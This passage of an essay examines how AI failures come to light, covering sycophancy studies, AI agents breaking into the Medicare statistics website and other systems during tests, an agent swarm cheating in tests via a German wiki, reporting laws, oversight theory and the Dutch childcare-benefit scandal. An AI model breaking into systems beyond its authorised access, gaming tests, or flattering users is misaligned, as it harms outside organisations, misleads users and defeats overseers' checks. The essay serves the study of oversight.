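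The study does not settle the matter, because its results are about the effect of skill and it includes no comparison with developers. The argument for public concern is about the effect of having a stake in AI, and a skilled user may have none. Such a user may also know a great deal about AI and, like the doctor reading an AI-drafted note, know things about the task that a tester does not.

Part of the connection between skill and visibility also comes from how they were defined. The AI model rated users' skill partly by whether they refined their requests and questioned the answers, and the clearest sign of low skill was accepting answers passively. A failure counts as visible only if the user corrects the chatbot or otherwise reacts. Writing "that's wrong, try again" therefore counts toward a user's skill rating and also makes the failure visible. Both measures miss a retired chemist who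 spots a wrong formula and looks it up in a textbook without telling the chatbot.

### Asking users what they noticed

Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people directly in an experiment. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, gave 24 students two faulty machine-learning programs to repair, each with four planted errors. Each student repaired one program with a chatbot that endorsed their mistaken ideas about what was wrong, and the other with a chatbot that corrected them. With the agreeable chatbot, students got worse results and spent more of their time following unhelpful advice.

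The researchers then asked the students whether they had noticed any difference between the two chatbots. Only seven of the 24 described a difference related to sycophancy. Of the other 17 (71%), 12 had noticed no difference and five mentioned something else, such as the formatting or the depth of the explanations. These 17 missed the failure even though they had just used both versions, a comparison that ordinary users seldom get. On average, the students rated the two about equally helpful and reliable. Some of those who did see a difference attributed it to how they had asked their questions.

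The students were beginners in a short session, and experts might have done better. One student said that wrong information is easy to spot for someone who knows the field. But neither familiarity with machine learning nor frequent use of chatbots predicted which students would notice errors. This fits poorly with the study of user skill, though a group of 24 could reveal only a large difference.

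General awareness of sycophancy did not help the students notice it much either. Twelve of them described chatbots in their daily lives that changed their answers to agree with them, but eight of those twelve had not identified the agreeable chatbot in the experiment.

Users' ratings can even be misleading. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that users gave a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual to conversations with Claude that had a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. Ratings were also above average when a user's beliefs about reality had actually become distorted, but well below average when the distortion affected value judgements or actions. Perhaps this is because people can come to regret what they did, while a false belief still seems true to the person who holds it. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and we don't know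 how the same people would have rated a less agreeable answer.

Users cannot notice some effects from within a single conversation. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom talked to a chatbot about a real conflict in their own lives. Each person was randomly assigned a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. Those assigned the sycophantic one became less willing to repair the relationship. They could not have known that a different answer would have left them more willing to apologise, because the effect can be found only by comparing the two groups.

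### How people on Reddit catch a flattering chatbot

Some users do notice sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the ChatGPT forum on Reddit, all from the second half of 2025. Many users recognised stock phrases, such as an opening that praised the question. Others ran small tests. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up proposed deliberately flawed business ideas, and the chatbot approved them all. Users also put the same request to a rival chatbot, looked the answer up elsewhere, or reworded a question to see whether the answer changed with their tone.

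Apart from spotting stock phrases, all these methods depend on something outside the answer, such as the user's knowledge, a second source or a second attempt. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) describes one such case from the same forum. ChatGPT told a user who wanted both sides of a disputed topic that no research supported the conservative position. The user then searched independently and found many peer-reviewed papers that did. A user who trusted the answer would not have noticed the error or reported it.

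In other cases, a third person noticed the failure. Noshin and Sultana quote a user whose friend, already mentally unwell, developed delusions over months of using ChatGPT and began sending people long AI-written texts about alternate realities. The friend was in no position to report this, but the user could see it. This supports step 3, because the observer was outside both the company and the conversation. However, the account is second-hand, nobody has checked it, and the friend might have developed delusions without a chatbot.

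Reddit posts cannot show how often users detect sycophancy. People who never noticed it have no reason to post, and those who post are younger, more Western and more comfortable with technology than users in general, as Noshin and colleagues acknowledge. Their counts are also rough, because they found posts by searching for 73 keywords, including general words like "letter", "press" and "conversation", and estimated attitudes by counting emotional words.

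By that estimate, 9.46% of the discussion was negative about sycophancy or similar behaviour and 9.96% was positive. Some users said a chatbot's reassurance had helped them through trauma or loneliness. So people who notice the same behaviour can disagree about whether it is a failure, and a developer that receives both kinds of comment still has to decide which to act on.

### What people expect to go wrong

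People tend to notice the faults they are looking for. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States about a fictional chatbot called Waso. They wrote 24 scenarios, two for each of 12 kinds of failure, and had eight specialists check them. Each participant saw one scenario. About half read only what the user was trying to do and had to suggest what might go wrong. The others also read what went wrong.

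People in the first group mostly thought of faults that appear in the answer. They mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output in 27.8% of their responses and made-up facts in 26.7%. They rarely mentioned how developers collect and use data, or that developers fail to explain what their systems cannot do.

In one scenario, a bored person asks Waso for the addresses of fun places nearby. Around 20 people read only this request, and they most often named wasted time and physical injury as consequences. A separate group of similar size also read that Waso had replied with a real person's name, email address and phone number, and about half of them identified the disclosure of private information. So people could often recognise this kind of failure when they saw it, even though the first group had not thought of it.

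People who did not use generative AI raised problems with data collection more often than users did. One non-user wrote that it was "built on the theft of intellectual properties and plagiarism". This gives some support to the idea that people other than a system's users should pay attention to its failures. But someone who has never used a chatbot must have learned about its training data elsewhere, perhaps from the news, and is repeating a concern that someone with better access found first. The survey included only 63 non-users, and their objection to data collection may be why they don't use generative AI.

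The survey measures which kinds of failure people think of, not whether they notice failures in practice. Its participants were also unusual in that 93% used generative AI. In most scenarios they imagined themselves as the user, which may have kept them from thinking about malicious use. Meta, itself an AI developer, paid for part of the work, though it would not obviously benefit from publicising a finding that the public overlooks problems with developers' data.

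### Which failures need measurement

A user can notice a failure when something independent of the chatbot contradicts its answer. Programmers have such a check whenever they run the code, and in the first WildChat study, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. Other kinds of failure need different checks, often ones that no single user has.

| Failure | What can reveal it |
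|---|---|
| Code that does not run, or instructions that do not match the screen | Trying to use the answer |
| A false statement on a subject the user knows | The user's own knowledge |
| A false statement on an unfamiliar subject | A second source or a specialist |
| A gradual change in the user's beliefs or behaviour | Friends and relatives, or an experiment with a comparison group |
| More errors for one group of people than for another | Many cases side by side |
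| Misuse of personal data in training | The developer's records, or private details that appear in answers |

Step 3 holds best for the first two rows, so a developer that relies on complaints will get a distorted picture of its product. Suppose one fault breaks the code of 1,000 programmers and 60% of them complain, while another gives 5,000 people bad information about their pensions and 5% of them complain. The company receives 600 complaints about the code and 250 about the pensions. If it ranks faults by the number of complaints, it will repair the code first, even if it has no financial motive to do so. Yet the pension fault affects five times as many people and may cost them more.

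Outsiders can measure some of these failures. Bo and colleagues needed only two chatbots and 24 students, and anyone with access to a model can send it test questions. But counting invisible failures requires many real conversations, and Potts and Sudhof knew of no public collection comparable to WildChat that covered the newest models, so they had to rerun old requests without any users. The developers of those models have the conversations on their own servers, subject to their privacy rules, so they are in the best position to count many of the failures that users don't report.

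## Failures that developers know about before the public does

Users can see a chatbot's wrong answers, but they aren't present for failures that happen while a developer is still training or testing a model. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all acknowledged that their agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser, had broken into the computers of real organisations during tests. The developer often knew about these failures first, contrary to what steps 2 and 3 would lead us to expect.

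### The Medicare breach

The best documented case comes from Australia, where a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament in November 2026 at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) contains a timeline based on them.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried to get non-public data from a government health agency and failed. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent was an internal model without the safeguards that public models usually have.

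OpenAI did not notice its agents' breach of the Medicare website when it happened. In July, after other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, the company reviewed billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. Its security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, using an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. The email reported a "security vulnerability", said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patients' records, and offered a briefing.

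Services Australia staff found the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily inbox check, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear of it until nine days after the email arrived. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting, adds that the agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public on 24 September, Australian time.

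| Period in 2026 | Length | Who knew of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| 10 to 24 September | 14 days | OpenAI and, increasingly, the Australian government |

The failure therefore went unnoticed for about eight weeks, then undisclosed to the public for about four. A duty to report promptly could have shortened only the second period. The government knew about the breach for the last two weeks of that period, and some of its staff worried that OpenAI would announce it before ministers were ready, which shows that governments as well as developers can have a reason to choose when the public hears about a failure.

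Albanese said OpenAI had taken too long. Richard Marles, acting prime minister while Albanese was abroad, called the delay "utterly unacceptable", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). But he also said the impact was relatively minor, because the agent had reached combined medical statistics but not any individual's data.

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), saying that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation and that it should have handled its response better. It said it had wanted to complete its investigation and then give the agencies a detailed account, but should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the Australian prime minister's department (PM&C) found both the timing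 and the method of the disclosure inadequate, but described OpenAI's cooperation since then as constructive.

It is hard to tell whether OpenAI's stake caused the delay. A university laboratory might also have wanted to finish its investigation before alarming a foreign government. Wanting to be thorough does not explain why the company wrote to a public inbox, but it could have done that out of carelessness as easily as out of a wish to avoid attention. If the company had been determined to hide the breach, it could have sent no email.

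### How other incidents became public

OpenAI was slower to acknowledge another case, in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki and used it to cheat in tests. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about this for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, though the accusation was about executives. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that the company had kept the matter quiet while its executives were dealing with the Hugging Face breach.

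Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Google told the public nearly two months later, when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. OpenAI was more open about the Hugging Face incident. It published a technical report and let an outside evaluator investigate.

Sometimes an outsider sees the failure first. OpenAI says that on 3 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, told the company that OpenAI's models had gone beyond the limits of one of the institute's tests. The institute could see this because it was running the test. OpenAI similarly found the Medicare breach in its own records. In both cases, finding the failure depended more on having the records than on having no stake in the outcome.

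By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's October article *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The Medicare and wiki incidents illustrate the range, from cheating in a test to entering a government website without permission.

The count of 19 is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave. OpenAI searched billions of runs, and a smaller search would probably have found fewer cases. Suppose two developers each had 30 incidents, but one searched its records and published 19 while the other never looked and published none. Anyone who ranked them by published incidents would put more trust in the developer that never looked, even though it had just as many incidents.

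People also disagree about what kind of failure these incidents were. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) argues that the test environments were faulty, and that the models did not outsmart their testers. He thinks cybersecurity standards that are years old would have prevented the incidents. If he is right, a security specialist with no knowledge of AI, given access to the test environments, could have warned the developers, but a member of the public could not have.

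### Employees who doubt their own models

Staff also know about models that the public has never used. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. Both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and staff have found these hard to contain or control in tests. Some staff think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. They are also debating whether future models should stay inside the companies.

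OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Medicare breach supports Anthropic's point, since the agent responsible was an internal model.

If a stake reliably kept people from noticing failures, these employees, whose salaries come from the companies that build the models, should be among the last to have such doubts. The Axios report is therefore evidence against a broad version of step 2, though weaker evidence than it first seems. "Many" could be a small share of the staff, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. Employees may also find it flattering to believe that their work is too powerful to release, and some are paid to look for dangerous behaviour.

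A narrower version of step 2 is still plausible. A stake could affect which warnings an executive acts on, as it may have done with the testers' doubts about GPT-4o, or which warnings the company publishes. The Axios report is not enough to establish whether this is happening at either company. Both say they are prepared to delay releases, but to judge whether they mean it, outsiders would need to know which models the companies had held back and for how long.

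According to the Australian review, developers have the best view of what their models can do and of the emerging risks, but even they do not yet know the full extent of those risks. OpenAI, for example, missed a great deal for eight weeks after the Medicare breach.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees who know about a problem can tell a manager, an outside evaluator, an official or a journalist. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, raised the question of what happens to those who talk to outsiders. The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026, reported that the company accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

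According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), three safety researchers fired by OpenAI published a letter on 8 October to the company's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council. They denied mishandling sensitive information and wrote that the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before. They also urged the company to keep its promise to let independent safety monitors in.

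According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said he had been told the problem was how he communicated with METR, an independent non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable and, according to the letter, took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

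OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers shared or which rule they broke, so outsiders cannot judge whether it would have dismissed someone who shared equally sensitive material for a reason unrelated to safety. Both accounts could also be partly true. A researcher might break the rules by sending an evaluator a document, and do so because the evaluator needed it to understand a danger.

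OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling such material. If confidential information regularly leaks through outside evaluators, a developer will give fewer of them access. But the dismissals may discourage other employees regardless of what the three researchers did. Suppose an engineer at OpenAI notices that a report to METR leaves out an awkward test result. She doesn't know exactly what her former colleagues did wrong, so she can't tell whether she would be fired for mentioning the result, and her safest course is to say nothing. A clear public statement of what staff may tell an evaluator would help her even if OpenAI never explained the dismissals.

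### What an outside evaluator can check

METR also examined Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) assesses whether AI was speeding up the company's own research, which matters because faster progress leaves less time to find and correct failures. Nobody could answer this by using Claude, so METR needed internal data, and Anthropic gave it access.

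METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research had probably caused most of the increase. But the public cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publication could help other developers go faster.

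Anthropic's reason for the redactions may well be sincere. If the evidence shows which uses of AI speed up research most, anyone who worries about the pace of AI should want it kept from competitors. But Anthropic would also lose a commercial advantage by publishing it, so a company that cared only about money would make the same redactions. A regulator or a second evaluator could read the full version in confidence and test METR's reasoning without revealing anything to Anthropic's competitors.

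METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that it understated the acceleration in research. Fast research is not itself a failure in the sense used here, and METR found fault with a document rather than a model, but outsiders rely on such documents to decide how worried to be. Anthropic may have given the evidence too little weight, chosen not to publish it, or made a different estimate in good faith.

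An evaluator with this kind of access can compare what a company has published with the company's own data, which users and journalists cannot do. But the evaluator depends on the company for those data, and may never learn that a folder exists if the company leaves it out. This is why staff who can speak freely to an evaluator are so valuable, and why the dispute over Korbak's contact with METR matters beyond the three people involved.

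### Laws on reporting and on staff who speak

Governments can also require developers to report failures. The rules in December 2026 are incomplete, as Fischer and Presta's survey shows.

| Place | Duty to report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York (RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) | From the beginning of 2027 | 72 hours |
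| United States, federal law | No clear duty | None |
| European Union (AI Act) | In force for the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" |
| Australia | Under consideration | None |

The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. The three American states require reports of "critical safety incidents", and Fischer and Presta judge the states' definitions so narrow that no agent's escape so far has clearly qualified. If the Medicare breach had qualified, California's rule would have required a report by about 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. A 72-hour rule would have required one by about 15 August. But the report would have gone to American state officials, who would have had to pass it on to the Australian government.

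European law has a similar difficulty. The AI Act covers "serious incidents" such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property, and the Hugging Face breach arguably caused none of these. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance is not binding. OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office anyway. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, which may show how much disclosure the law requires.

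In November, Australia's government accepted all 18 recommendations of its AI review, including one to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. This does not yet create a duty to report, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

Protection for staff is narrower still. California's SB 53 bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees who work on serious safety risks and report a substantial danger to public safety or a violation of SB 53. This covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or people with responsibility inside the company. The law does not list journalists or private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who took a concern to METR without permission could not count on this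 provision, even though METR might understand the concern better than an official would.

### What public pressure can and cannot do

A person who visited the Medicare statistics website in July 2026 would probably have seen nothing wrong, even if they followed AI closely. Step 3 does not work at all for this kind of failure until someone with access discloses it.

Publicity changed what happened afterwards. OpenAI had known about the breach for six weeks when Albanese announced it. Within five days the company had apologised and promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reports. A week later its chief strategy officer appeared before Australian lawmakers, and by November a review had made recommendations on reporting. In the German case, OpenAI spoke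 publicly about the need for transparency after Reuters published its story.

These events are some evidence that pressure can lead to disclosure, but most of the pressure came from a prime minister, a parliament and a news agency. A government can investigate a company or pass a law about it, which newspaper readers cannot do alone. Voters' interest probably gave the politicians a reason to act quickly, but it is difficult to say how much it mattered, because the breach of a government website would have concerned ministers even if few voters had been following AI.

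Pressure can also discourage developers from looking for failures. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach by searching its old records, and the discovery led to weeks of bad publicity. Another developer might conclude that it is safer not to search. The reporting laws do not remove this temptation if the deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, because a company does not have to report an incident it never discovers. Lawmakers could require developers to search their agents' records regularly, and could let an outside evaluator check a random sample of the records that the developer had marked as harmless.

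## What happens when only the people affected raise the alarm

Nobody outside OpenAI could see the Medicare breach, so no victim could have reported it. Many other failures harm particular people, and those who think broad public attention is unnecessary would leave such failures to the people harmed and whoever acts for them. Political theorists have argued about this kind of arrangement for a century. Two recent cases test it: a Dutch scandal over childcare benefits, and the harm that families and American states blame on ChatGPT.

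### Bystanders and fire alarms

The American journalist Walter Lippmann made the classic argument against relying on the general public in *The Phantom Public* (1925). He admitted that he followed public affairs for a living and still could not form a worthwhile opinion on every question voters face, and that he had never met anyone who could. He thought education would not help much, because problems change faster than schools can teach them.

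Lippmann distinguished agents, who deal with the substance of a matter, from bystanders, who can only support or oppose the agents. The same person can be an agent in one affair and a bystander in another. Farmers who use the trains are bystanders in a railway strike, for example, while railwaymen are bystanders in a dispute over farm tariffs. Lippmann wrote that bystanders arrive in the middle of the third act and leave before the end, staying just long enough to pick a hero and a villain. He therefore wanted the parties to a dispute to settle it between themselves, since "they alone know what the trouble really is".

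He did leave the public one job, which is to back the party willing to follow a rule when another party tries to get its way by sheer power. The public does this only in a crisis, and only after somebody else has challenged the powerful party. For AI, this means that a person with no connection to a system has little to do until a nurse, a tenant or a trade union has challenged its owner.

McCubbins and Schwartz made a related argument in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). Critics had accused the American Congress of neglecting to supervise government agencies, and McCubbins and Schwartz replied that it had two ways of supervising them. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the first, "police patrol" oversight, as active, direct and costly, with legislators reading documents, commissioning studies and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up a system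 that lets citizens and interest groups monitor the agencies, and it steps in when they complain.

A patrol spends much of its time on decisions that hurt nobody. An inspector who audited AI systems at random might spend a week on a program that recommends films, while an alarm would send the same inspector to a woman whose housing benefit has stopped. But the theory mainly explains why legislators prefer alarms. Alarms save them work but can leave much of it to the woman, who has to realise that something is wrong, find somewhere to complain, and reach an official willing to act.

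### Who counts as affected

The philosopher John Dewey answered Lippmann in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). Dewey argued that a deal between two people is private if it affects only them, but if it affects others seriously enough that somebody ought to manage the effects, those others form a public. Suppose a developer sells a hiring program to a supermarket chain and both are happy with it. The job applicants had no part in the sale, but on Dewey's account they form a public.

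This counts more people as affected without calling on those whom a system never touches. Dewey worried that the people in such a public often do not know that they form one. Rejected applicants, for example, seldom meet and may not know that a program read their applications. Dewey thought members of a public could recognise their shared interest only if somebody investigated the consequences and published the results. He also left it to lay people to identify problems and to experts to fix them, just as the person wearing a shoe knows where it pinches and the shoemaker knows how to mend it.

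In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin described a logical problem with the idea that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. We cannot know who is affected until we know what the decision is, and the decision depends on who takes part and which options they consider. Suppose a city wants a program to choose which flats to inspect for damp. Ranking flats by age would miss tenants in badly built new blocks, and ranking them by number of complaints would miss tenants who are afraid of their landlord, so the city cannot know whom the program will miss until it chooses a ranking. Goodin concluded that it is safest to include everyone whom any option might affect, which can come close to including everyone.

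Goodin was writing about votes. Oversight is easier because an official can wait to see who complains, but waiting does nothing to prevent the first round of harm.

### Why small losses go unreported

People who know they share a loss may still do nothing about it. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a faulty program overcharges 100,000 customers by €40 each, and a lawsuit to recover all the money would cost €50,000. Together the customers would get back €4 million. But anyone who paid for the lawsuit alone would spend €50,000 to recover €40, so each waits for someone else to pay.

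Now suppose the program takes €80,000 from each of 50 customers. The total is again €4 million, but any one of them would come out ahead by suing alone. In general, a person gains by acting alone if

*sG* > *C*

where *G* is what the whole group would gain, *s* is that person's share of it, and *C* is the cost of acting.

A system that relies on individual complaints will respond more readily to large losses for a few people than to small losses for many, even when the totals are equal. Institutions can change this by relieving individuals of the cost of suing, as when a lawyer takes a share of the winnings or a public official sues on everyone's behalf.

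The Dutch parents fought, as Olson's theory predicts for people who each stand to lose a great deal, but it still took them years to win.

### What the Dutch risk model did

About 583,000 Dutch households receive childcare benefit. The tax authority's benefits department pays it in advance and checks later, which leaves the system open to abuse. From 2011, politicians pressed the department to focus on fraud, and the pressure grew after a gang brought people from Bulgaria to claim benefits in their names. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes what followed.

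In 2013 the department began using a model that learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. It compared each new application with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare, and gave the application a risk score between 0 and 1. According to one account from the department, staff checked the 100 highest-scoring applications each month; according to another, they checked, in principle, everything above 0.8 and then the next highest. The staff checking an application could not see why it had scored highly.

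A high score could delay a payment and usually led to a request for documents. If the documents were in order, the department paid what it owed, including arrears.

One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. The department's director said that not being Dutch raised the score but could not produce a high score by itself. For foreign applicants, the right to benefit depends on lawful residence, and the model had no indicator for that. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that the nationality indicator was unnecessary and discriminatory. Records show it in use from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authority said it dated back to 2013. The department reportedly removed it because retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict mistakes, not because anyone had complained.

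A separate team that investigated organised fraud also used nationality. When it received a tip about a childminding agency, for example, staff looked up the nationalities of the parents who used it. In two cases they requested the details of every applicant with a particular nationality. The regulator judged this discriminatory as well. But the tax authority said the model did not choose the fraud team's cases, although the team sometimes consulted the model's scores.

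Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) imposed fines of €2.75 million for these two practices and for unnecessarily storing Dutch citizens' second nationalities. The finance minister accepted the findings and said that foreign applicants should never have been more likely to be checked.

### What the repayment rules did

The model affected who had to prove their claim, but the penalty for failing to prove it came from the tax authority's interpretation of the law. For years the authority required parents who could not show that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs to repay the entire year's benefit. The highest administrative court supported this interpretation until October 2019, when it ruled that the law allowed the authority to reclaim a smaller amount.

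A hypothetical example separates the two effects. A mother receives €10,000 in benefit and cannot account for €300 of her own contribution. In this example, a Dutch mother has a 2% chance of being checked and a foreign mother has a 6% chance. The table shows the average amount that mothers in each position would have to repay.

| | All-or-nothing rule | Proportionate rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of a check | €200 | €6 |
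| 6% chance of a check | €600 | €18 |

With these numbers, removing the bias from the model would cut the foreign mother's expected loss from €600 to €200. Changing only the repayment rule would cut it to €18, but she would still face three times as many checks as her Dutch neighbour, which is unjust however small the loss.

The scale of the scandal also suggests that the model was only part of the cause. The scandal harmed tens of thousands of parents, but if staff checked 100 applications a month, the model sent them only about 3,100 in the 31 months for which records show the nationality indicator. The comparison is rough, since the model was in use for longer and staff may have checked more than 100 a month. Still, calling the affair a disaster caused by an algorithm overstates what the records show. Officials investigated whole childminding agencies, and a rule turned small gaps in paperwork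 into ruinous debts. These practices could have caused most of the harm without a computer model.

### How long the parents waited

In 2014 the Dutch tax authority stopped the benefits of several hundred families who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven. The lawyer Eva González Pérez, whose husband ran the agency, took up their cases. Her stake in the outcome gave her a reason to keep looking for what the officials had done wrong.

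The parents soon had support from people with no such stake. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the benefits department, wrote in a memo that the department had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her managers did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in late 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, reported that the department's approach in the case was disproportionately harsh, but this did not settle the matter either. A later advisory committee concluded that the department had deliberately sought out the limits of enforcement and gone beyond them.

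In the terms used earlier, the department had noticed the failure by March 2017 at the latest. It then gave the failure too little weight and did not disclose its own lawyer's opinion.

The use of nationality came to light separately. In April 2017 somebody told the data protection authority that the department was recording the second nationalities of Dutch applicants, and probably checking foreigners more often. A similar tip followed in July, and that month the tax authority replied that it held no such data on Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the department's director admitted that this answer had been wrong or incomplete.

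The regulator then had to press for information. It asked questions on 8 July 2019 and, after delays, formally demanded answers by 20 September, according to an internal finance ministry note, *Reactie op verzoek om inlichtingen inzake onderzoek Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens naar Belastingdienst/Toeslagen*. Citing privacy law, an employee had deleted the results of searches that counted applications by nationality, so the regulator could not establish whether the department had run these searches every month as planned. According to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, the regulator's chairman said that the tax authority had misled his investigators several times.

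The first tip was also partly mistaken. It concerned second nationalities, which the department stored and the fraud team looked up, but the risk model never used them. The model distinguished only between Dutch and not Dutch. People harmed by a system can often describe the harm much better than the mechanism behind it, so an official who answers only their literal question can deny the mechanism without examining the harm.

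Journalists and members of parliament prevented that here. Computable reports that the broadcaster RTL and the newspaper *Trouw* jointly investigated the use of second nationality. In parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten repeatedly asked about the parents' treatment. A letter from the Staatssecretarissen van Financiën (2021) shows that Omtzigt was still raising problems with the ministry's answers on nationality in November 2020.

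*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), a parliamentary committee's report published in December 2020, concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed lawmakers and judges as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021, nearly seven years after the Eindhoven families lost their benefits.

### The emails of March 2025

Unlike the Dutch parents, who knew they were in trouble, some of the first people to alert OpenAI to a problem with ChatGPT thought something wonderful had happened to them.

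Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many strange emails. The writers said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the messages to a few senior colleagues and asked them to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails had put this new behaviour "on our radar".

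A fire alarm system relies on people to report harm, so it would have worked poorly for these messages, whose writers were reporting a benefit. Somebody at OpenAI had to read an enthusiastic email and suspect that its author was unwell. The company could have looked for more such cases in its own records, but its investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation.

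Some OpenAI employees had worried about this kind of harm for years. In 2020 the company supplied the model behind Replika, an AI companion app, and many users fell in love with their companions. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

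OpenAI had also worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to survey more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and follow 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use was the cause, since lonely people may turn to a chatbot more. The findings appeared online in March 2025, the same month as the emails. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the safety researchers considered prompting people in very long sessions to take a break but were unsure how hard to push for it. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. OpenAI didn't act on the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

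The objection to the study may have been fair, but a break reminder is cheap enough for a company to try before the evidence is conclusive.

### From families to attorneys general

Adam Raine, a teenager in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2024. In March 2025 he began talking to it about suicide, and he died in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI in August for wrongful death. The company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. This count cannot show how many of them would have had a crisis anyway.

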